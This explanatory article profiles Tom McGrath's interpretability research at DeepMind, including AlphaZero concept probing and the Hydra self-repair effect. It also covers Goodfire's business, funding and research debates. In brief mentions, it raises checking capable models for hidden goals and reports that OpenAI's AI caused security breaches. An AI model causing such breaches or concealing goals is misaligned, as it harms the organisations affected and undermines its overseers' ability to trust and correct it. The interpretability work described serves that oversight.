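# Tom McGrath, Goodfire and the case for applied interpretability

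## What did McGrath's research at DeepMind find?

Tom McGrath is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it does. McGrath worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2019 to 2023, then founded Goodfire with two partners in 2024 to make interpretability useful, and is its chief scientist. Two studies from the DeepMind years matter most for what followed. The first was a search for human chess concepts inside a program trained without any human games. In the second, parts of a language model were switched off, and later parts made up for much of the loss.

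In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath described starting with a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics and suspecting by 2016 that AI "could be pretty big". McGrath turned to machine learning, joined DeepMind's safety team and began working on interpretability there. According to McGrath, the field was long unfashionable, and many people doubted that a network held anything meaningful to find. In a biography for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, McGrath also lists work at DeepMind on training data and on evaluating general-purpose reinforcement learning agents.

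### Terms and tools

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open language model, has 4,096 of them after each layer for every word or word fragment it processes. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the final outputs are good, but nobody specifies or labels what the activations represent. "Mechanistic" interpretability explains the outputs in terms of these internal parts. In the interview, McGrath contrasted it with methods that only relate inputs to outputs, and with methods that build a simpler stand-in model and explain that instead.

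Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the fact that a sentence is in French. They can train a probe, a small second model that predicts "French" or "not French" from the network's activations. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple model can extract. But the network may not use the information, so researchers also need the other basic tool, ablation. They switch off a part of the network, or replace its output with what it produced on an unrelated input, and measure how the network's answer changes.

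Both tools need a unit to work on. Single neurons, the obvious choice, work poorly because many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. McGrath gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that fires for both car wheels and cat ears. McGrath still found this encouraging, because a neuron that fires for two or three things, rather than for everything, suggests a manageable code. Researchers came to think that networks store concepts as patterns spread over many neurons, with each neuron taking part in several patterns. A pattern that stands for one concept is called a feature.

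A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide auxiliary network that finds features without a list of concepts drawn up beforehand. It learns to rebuild the activations from a few active features out of a very large set. In the notation of Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, it rewrites what a layer contributes, $\mathbf{c}$, as

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{e} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{v}_i,$$

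where each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of one feature, $\beta_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the error left over. The number of active features $k$ is usually below 500. SAEs caught on at about the time McGrath was leaving DeepMind, and the two studies below rely on probes and ablation.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or rules of thumb. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses those outputs to explore continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the network without the search. They followed the network, a stack of 20 blocks, over a training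 run of one million steps. The choice of AlphaZero matters because, unlike a language model or an image classifier, it had no human data from which it could pick up human concepts.

The team defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), lists 93 such functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written formula for judging positions, and 116 that the team wrote. Some have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the side to move still has both bishops. Others are counts, such as the difference in pawns, or graded scores for things like king safety and piece mobility.

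To test a concept, the team drew positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, and computed for each position both the concept's value and AlphaZero's activations. It then trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 or so others. For a graded concept the probe is a weighted sum of the activations $\mathbf{z}_d$ at block $d$, and training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ to minimise

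$$\big(\mathbf{w}^\top[\mathbf{z}_d, 1] - c\big)^2 + \lambda\,|\mathbf{w}|$$

on average over the positions. The second term penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero, so the probe leans on few activations. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout. The team repeated all this at every block, for a series of copies of the network saved during training. The result is a map, for each concept, of where in the network a probe could read it and from what point in training.

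For the concept "could the opponent checkmate the side to move in one move?", $c$ is 1 or 0 and the probe outputs a probability. The team balanced the sample between the two answers and rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. The map includes two baselines. At depth zero the probe's input is the raw board, and at training step zero it is the output of a network with random weights, so any improvement over both must come from what the network learned. For the mate threat, accuracy rises all the way through the network. Recognising such a threat means looking a move ahead, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network does a little planning before any search begins.

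Probes predicted many other concepts poorly at every depth until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose steeply across the first blocks and levelled off by about the tenth. For Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, the preprint reports an $r^2$ above 0.75, so the probe accounted for more than three quarters of the variation.

In 12 extreme cases, the probe's estimate of that score favoured White more than Stockfish's own did, and in all 12 Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. The team's hypothesis, which fits these cases well, is that AlphaZero's network accounts for the coming capture because AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to, because Stockfish searches further whenever an exchange is under way.

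Stockfish's scores for threats and for material (the value of the pieces on the board) at first became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, then harder late in training as AlphaZero grew stronger, perhaps because its assessments had moved away from Stockfish's.

The team also asked which concepts predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material and space began to predict it at about 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility predicted little of it until about 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled near those in beginners' chess books after 128,000 steps.

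AlphaZero's openings changed in the same stretch of training. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its probability almost evenly over all 20 legal first moves. Over roughly the next 30,000 steps, it adopted the standard ones. The combined probability of four common replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 percent, the level expected by chance, to 80 percent.

Kramnik, who had not yet seen the other results, compared games between saved versions and judged that the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely, while the 32,000-step version evaluated it soundly. The later version won all 100 games between them. The team infers that basic concepts came first and made good openings recognisable. The timing supports this, but nobody altered a concept inside the model to see whether its openings changed.

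AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. In the earliest recorded games, human players overwhelmingly preferred one first move, and their choices broadened over five centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with every first move and narrowed its choices during training. Separate training runs also settled on different replies to the same opening. In the Ruy Lopez, two runs gave the Berlin defence about 90 percent of the probability and two gave it less than 8 percent.

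The method's main weakness is that probes can read concepts from a network that the network does not use. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes establish correlation, not causation, and a probe may also succeed by detecting some other quantity that tends to accompany the concept. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the mix of pieces each side holds, is probably a concept that probes could read but AlphaZero did not use. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the network's evaluation.

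People also had to write the list of concepts. When the team decomposed the activations without such a list, it could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later blocks. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, called the study a significant improvement but raised the concern that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier domains where nobody can code the concepts reliably.

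The paper ends with the question of whether people could learn something new from such a network. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) later tested this with four grandmasters.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a problem with ablation, the method of removing part of a network to see what breaks. They had set out to automate ablation studies, which seem a natural way to find out what a network uses if probes cannot settle the question.

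They worked on a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several "heads" that move information between words, and an MLP part, which processes each word position separately. Every part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. They prompted the model with 1,209 unfinished factual statements from a dataset called Counterfact, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and stops just before his sport.

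Because the parts add up, the researchers could measure how much each one matters to the leading answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the part itself adds to that answer's logit. They calculated it by passing only the part's output through the model's final conversion step, with the normalisation (a rescaling of the residual stream before that step) held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the part is ablated, including the effects of any changes this causes downstream. To measure it, they replaced the part's output with its output on other prompts from the dataset, using 15 alternatives because single replacements gave noisy results.

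For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a part was smaller than the part's direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the part's own contribution and may also break later parts that depended on it.

The reason was self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated earlier layer. When the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers also contributed to the repair. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the leading answer, which the researchers called erasure. When the ablation reduced attention's contribution to that logit, these layers lowered it less.

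An example with invented numbers shows what this does to an ablation. The figures are contributions to the logit of the leading answer.

| Part of the model | Intact | Layer A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Later attention layer B | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Late MLP layer | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Everything else | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| **Logit of the leading answer** | **8.0** | **6.8** |

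Layer A contributed 4.0, yet ablating it lowers the total by only 1.2, because layer B gains 1.5 and the late MLP layer subtracts 1.3 less. If "everything else" includes a layer C that contributes 1.5 and has no backup, ablating C lowers the total by the full 1.5. A researcher who ranked layers by ablation would then put C above A, although A contributes more than twice as much in the intact model.

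As in that table, later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss from ablating a middle layer, where self-repair was strongest. The repair was also very predictable. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the downstream response, though this doesn't mean that 92 percent of the loss was restored. When earlier layers were ablated, other attention layers did much of the compensating. By layer 23, nearly all of it came from the MLP layers reducing their own effect.

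It was unclear why a model would have this property. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen "backup" heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour models that can work without it. They did not establish whether the effect extended beyond factual prompts or what the compensating heads were responding to.

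### What later work found about self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024) took up the first of these questions in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated individual attention heads, a much smaller intervention than removing a whole layer, in several model families on general text. They found self-repair in the later layers of many models. It was partial on average but varied widely from one word to the next, and sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head.

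Part of the effect comes from normalisation and doesn't require any other part of the network to change. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. The output of a head that raises the correct answer's logit usually points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they offer the figure only as a rough indication. The effect also depends on how the head is ablated. Replacing its output with zeros changes the stream's size most, and for one head they examined, this could raise the correct answer's logit even though the head had been helping.

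They also traced the erasure that McGrath's team had seen in whole MLP layers to a small number of neurons. In their example, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. If the first is deleted, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama 7B, where an MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most active repairing neuron restored 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they sampled. The neurons responsible for the repair varied from prompt to prompt.

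Rushing and Nanda don't see repair as much of a problem in practice. Researchers who map a circuit, the set of parts responsible for some behaviour, mostly need to know whether a part belongs in it. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out after partial repair. Repair could still mislead researchers about borderline parts, or on narrow tasks where it is nearly complete.

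Work from 2026 suggests that much of self-repair is visible without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues ran seven families of open models on ordinary text and found that in five of them each layer partly reverses what the layer just before it wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer in some cases pushed in the direction of the missing output, much as in the Hydra study. They warn that removing a contribution puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and that this last response may have a separate cause. The layer-by-layer reversal probably doesn't explain all self-repair, because it is absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first saw backup heads, and is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, whereas the Hydra study found erasure in late layers.

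*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and treats apparent self-repair as opposition already at work in the intact model. The test case was completing a sentence with the right one of two names, the task on which Wang and colleagues had found backup heads. All seven of the heads that followed the paper's proposed law were counterweights, which push against the answer even before any ablation. On this account, when an ablation removes some of the support for the answer, the counterweights push against it less, and this looks like repair.

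Two other papers suggest that this leaves something out. In GPT-2 small, on the same task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turned the main heads down in steps of a quarter. The output of the known backup heads grew at each step, by 15 percent in all, while that of randomly chosen heads barely moved. The newest study, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), separates the two processes within one model, Pythia-410M, by removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time. The backup response grew. Meanwhile copy suppression, in which certain heads hold down a word that other heads are copying from the text, faded almost to nothing. (McGrath had worked on copy suppression at DeepMind as well.)

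The same study provides some evidence about what compensating heads respond to, a question the Hydra paper left open. The researchers blocked only the direct route from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads. The backup heads did not compensate, so losing that direct signal is not enough by itself to trigger them.

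## Why start a company to do interpretability?

McGrath left DeepMind in 2023, still excited about interpretability but without a plan. In the 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath described thinking it over at South Park Commons, a community in San Francisco, and deciding to try to make interpretability useful. It was still unclear what the field was good for, but McGrath guessed that it would be good for a lot, and that "the best way to test that is to start a company".

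McGrath wrote a document proposing an interpretability business. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam had meanwhile been discussing many of the same ideas. Ho had founded RippleMatch, which makes AI software for recruiting, and Balsam was its founding engineer. Balsam had led the effort to add generative AI to the product, and found it hard to build on a system whose workings nobody could see. The company needed to guarantee that its software wasn't biased, which according to Balsam made language models almost unusable for some purposes. Balsam came to think the only thing worth working on was reducing the risks of AI. Ho reached the same conclusion, and the two gave notice within a week of each other. People in the field put them in touch with McGrath, and the three founded Goodfire in 2024, with Ho as chief executive and Balsam as chief technology officer.

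### The arguments for a company

McGrath wanted to test interpretability outside research papers. SAEs had recently given the field metrics to improve, such as how few features an SAE needs and how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. McGrath welcomed these metrics but called them proxies. A better score doesn't show whether a developer can fix a model that misbehaves.

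McGrath also expected customers to improve the research. Goodfire would release demonstrations, people would try to build things with them, and the company would learn from the failures what to study next. He said some methods make for "a cool paper" but don't work very well in practice, while others are already as good as they need to be.

Paying customers are an imperfect test of the method, though. They may value the skill of Goodfire's staff more than the method, and they may buy before they know whether it works. Some of the uses that matter most for safety, such as checking a very capable model for hidden goals, may also have only a few possible buyers, the companies that train such models.

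Interpretability needs a lot of computing power, and Balsam thought a private company could raise the money for it fastest. McGrath's figures in the same interview show the scale. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. An SAE for a single place in that model might have 3 billion, and McGrath saw no reason not to use 12 billion. Researchers might reasonably want one each for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer, or 96 in all. At 12 billion parameters each, the SAEs would have about 1.15 trillion, roughly 144 times as many as the model they explain.

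Most of the compute for training one SAE goes to running the language model to produce the activations the SAE learns from, so Goodfire saved the activations to disk and reused them for many training runs.

Offering the result to users is a further engineering problem. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of its Claude model that kept one feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, artificially high. McGrath pointed out that a developer can build a single fixed edit like this into the model, but letting every user turn any of 34 million features up or down is much harder. Balsam said parts of this problem were still unsolved, and expected that a working product would need to combine several techniques, as most production software does.

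Asked why Goodfire was not a nonprofit, Balsam gave the need for capital and the value of making something people would pay for. Balsam added that Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so that it can keep its mission of reducing risks from AI at the centre. This legal form lets directors weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. It doesn't settle what they will do when the two conflict. (The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, disclosed a very small investment in Goodfire.)

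### McGrath's replies to two doubts

Some sceptics think that networks contain concepts that people will never understand. McGrath answered that sceptics had been scaling back their claims for years. They had at first expected no interpretable concepts at all, then said that the ones researchers had found were unimportant, and had since moved to subtler objections. McGrath granted that researchers had begun with the easy concepts, and that some of the rest might be very hard to interpret or might never be worth the effort. But people have come to understand relativity and learned to build rockets, so McGrath thought "never" was a very strong claim.

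Labenz asked what an uninterpretable feature would look like. McGrath described a feature that the model needs to work sensibly, but whose activating inputs and ablation effects make no sense to researchers, however long they try. McGrath didn't know whether anyone had ever found such a feature. People had given up on features after a short look, but in McGrath's experience, those who spent longer and traced a feature's connections usually made progress.

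Ho made a related argument in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay that credits McGrath and Balsam for key insights. Biologists work with imperfect measurements, whereas researchers can record everything that happens in a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Ho also wrote that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain. These are good replies to the view that the work is hopeless, but they are less reassuring for safety, because the few features nobody understands could be the dangerous ones.

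McGrath also replied to people who think some other method will always do better than interpretability at any given task. The obvious rival is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. McGrath thought it very unlikely that such methods would always do better, and noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to shape a chatbot's behaviour, is effective in some ways but brittle. McGrath borrowed a friend's comparison with wheat, which farmers improved for millennia by keeping the plants they liked and which genetic engineers can now change directly. The comparison explains what McGrath hoped for, but genetic engineering works because biologists already know a good deal about what genes do. People disagreed about whether anyone understands neural networks well enough to do the same.

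### Products, customers and funding

Goodfire first set out to sell a tool to software developers. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) promised a product that would give developers insight into a model's internal processes and precise control over its output, with less retraining and trial and error over prompts. Balsam told Labenz that the first public version would let people chat with a Llama model, see which features were active and change them. By the next funding round, in 2025, Goodfire had a "flagship" platform called Ember. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* described it as a way to program any model's internals directly.

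Goodfire did not mention Ember when it announced its third round in February 2026. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a "model design environment" that Goodfire's researchers use and deploy with customers. Goodfire said it chooses its partners selectively and would take on a few more who want custom models. The business seems to have moved from a general tool towards joint projects with a small number of organisations. Goodfire gave no reason in the announcement, but contact with customers may have changed the company's direction, as McGrath had predicted, or too few developers may have wanted the tool.

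Goodfire's named partners were the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente. Arc and Prima Mente build models of biological data, and Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. Goodfire also reported halving a language model's hallucinations (false statements) by using interpretability in training. These are the kinds of results McGrath's test required. But Hsu's endorsement appeared in Goodfire's own funding announcement, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement states the company's revenue or number of paying customers.

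Goodfire has raised $207 million over the three rounds.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A | 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital |

These sums reflect what investors believe Goodfire may become worth, and don't show that interpretability is useful. Anthropic's part in the 2025 round is somewhat better evidence, since Anthropic does leading interpretability research and can judge the work. Even so, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, implied that success is uncertain when he called the field "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

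*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, published by The Information in November 2026, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had been trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its leaders, including the chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. A company that looks to Goodfire for help with an urgent problem comes closer to meeting McGrath's test than an investor does, but considering a purchase falls short of solving the problem with Goodfire's tools. OpenAI may also have wanted the research more than the product. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, a newsletter from The Information, reported that the talks covered a possible acquisition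 or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also published that November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards.

### DeepMind's turn towards usefulness

McGrath's old laboratory moved in a similar direction without customers. Its mechanistic interpretability team, which Deng credits McGrath with founding, includes Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of self-repair in individual attention heads. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where it had an advantage over other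 researchers, and measure its progress empirically.

The team had already found a task on which a simpler method did better than SAEs. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a progress update from earlier in 2025, compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the activations did better than probes on SAE features. The team then cut back its basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool.

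This bears on the doubt that some other method will always win. The method that won here was a probe, which also reads the network's activations, so the result counts more against SAEs, on which Goodfire had built its first demonstrations, than against interpretability as a whole. The task also suited probes, because the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to detect. An SAE can still help when researchers don't know what to look for.

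DeepMind's change of direction also weakens the claim that a company is the best test. A team inside a large laboratory can pick a practical problem, compare its method with a simpler alternative and publish the result even if its method does worse. A start-up has less reason to publish such a result. But the DeepMind team chooses its own problems, and outside customers may bring ones that researchers would not have thought of.

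Some in the field disagreed that usefulness should come first. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks fully, on the grounds that a mechanistic explanation makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. It cites progress in finding simpler circuits that still faithfully match what the network does. Goodfire tries to pursue both usefulness and full understanding. In its February 2026 announcement, it called itself a research lab "at our roots" and promised to keep funding basic research alongside its work for customers.

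### Are neurons readable after all?

The most disputed result of that basic research concerns the original reason for using SAEs, which was that single neurons seemed unreadable. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata had done some of the early studies of neurons at OpenAI, and had advised Goodfire before joining it. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and proposes studying neurons directly.

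One of its targets is a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. McGrath gave a very similar car-and-cat example of polysemanticity in 2024, and Cammarata disputes that kind of interpretation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars.

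Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new one. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest models covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several for specific kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the smallest models should instead have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

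Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

On this account, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs come from how it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Whether it has one job or several depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata accepts that the percentages change with that choice and with how many weak activations one includes, and treats them as a rough guide.

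Goodfire published more systematic measurements on November 10, with McGrath among the authors. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, in three ways:

- They ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. This suggests that a small share of strong activations does most of the work.
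- They traced what makes each neuron fire and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than any other.
- AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When its word-by-word predictions replaced the neuron's strong activations, they recovered 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of what such a replacement could restore.

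These results make Cammarata's claim more credible, but the strongest ones come from the easiest task, telling a passage that activates a neuron from random text, which doesn't require a very exact description. The 2.9 percent rise in error may also matter more than it seems. McGrath said in 2024 that companies spend heavily on small reductions in this error, and that the performance lost by inserting an SAE could equal the difference between a $1 million and a $10 million model. Self-repair may also have kept the rise down. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

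The objections came before these measurements. MIT Technology Review's article, as *Media Monitor* summarises it, quotes admirers who called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, and three researchers who were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, however, Potts (2025) praised the field's pace of innovation and discussed how researchers should respond to people who dismiss it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant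 change to the big picture.

The November measurements partly address Potts's criticism, since Goodfire now has data where the essay had mostly examples and preliminary estimates. They do much less to address Hilton's, because even a good description of every neuron wouldn't explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter and that some readers have taken the claims too far.

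If Cammarata is right, Goodfire may have less need for the very large SAEs that McGrath described in 2024, and the argument that interpretability needs private capital is weaker. The argument still has some force, because running AI agents on the neurons of a large model is also expensive.

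## Can scientists learn something new by interpreting a model?

Some of Goodfire's partners build scientific models. These learn mainly from data about nature, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, rather than from human text. McGrath believes that people can learn new science from them. He argues that when a model predicts some part of nature better than existing theory does, it probably contains information that the theory lacks, and that interpretability can extract this information in a form people can use.

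*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors. Such a system would be useful as it is, but if doctors also understood the reasons behind its diagnoses, they could combine these with their own knowledge and perhaps make new breakthroughs.

Good prediction doesn't guarantee new knowledge, though. A model may do better than people only because it computes faster or relies on an artifact of data collection. A pattern researchers extract from it is a hypothesis until an experiment tests it, and a simpler analysis of the same data might have revealed it too.

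The idea is older than Goodfire. The 2021 AlphaZero preprint ends with it, posed as a question, and McGrath argued for it in the 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. In Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath named the programme "scientific abundance" and promised a second essay about it. The second essay was not listed on Goodfire's blog by April 2026 and doesn't seem to have appeared since.

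### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues, including McGrath, looked for concepts that people didn't have, whereas the 2021 study mostly tested concepts that people had already written down. A journal published the work in 2025. Chess suits this question because people have studied it for centuries and a new idea is much easier to check in chess than at the frontier of biology.

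The team started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The team assumed that some concept explains the preference, and looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations that satisfies

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t} \quad \text{for every move } t,$$

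where $\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and an inferior one. In words, the concept must be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. For a concept that good play avoids, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that qualify, the team favoured those that use few activations.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. When they strengthened the direction for one of these concepts inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. So these directions can affect play, which the probes in the 2021 study could not establish.

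Many of the directions that the search finds are familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the team filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

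The second filter tested for novelty. The team recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. At the layer they used, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1 percent. A concept that passes is less typical of human play, but some human players may still know it.

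Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per round | Correct before | Correct after |
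|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on very few puzzles. The largest gain was five puzzles and the smallest was one. Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so some of the gain could come from practice, easier puzzles in the last round, or a general feel for AlphaZero's style. The team acknowledges that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to test these explanations, and the team had made the same comparison with its student networks.

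The individual puzzles show more clearly what the players may have learned. In one opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's defences, then retreated it to that square. In one critical line, the weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Provoking a weakness with a bishop is an old idea, but the team thinks the planned sacrifice may be new. This grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another concept, valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

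The study therefore proposed new concepts and gave modest evidence that experts can learn them. It did not test whether the grandmasters played better chess afterwards.

### Known biology in a DNA model

Goodfire first applied the idea to nature with Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence by training on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA and RNA. A language model can answer questions in words, but Evo 2 outputs only genetic letters, so researchers have more reason to study its internal workings.

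In Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), McGrath and six colleagues described training SAEs on the model's activations. They focused on layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version because its features looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. Some features were active on DNA that codes for proteins, and others on the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Others marked genes for RNA molecules that help build proteins, or DNA that viruses had left in bacteria. Some features even corresponded to the helices and sheets that parts of a protein fold into, although Evo 2 learned only from genetic sequences.

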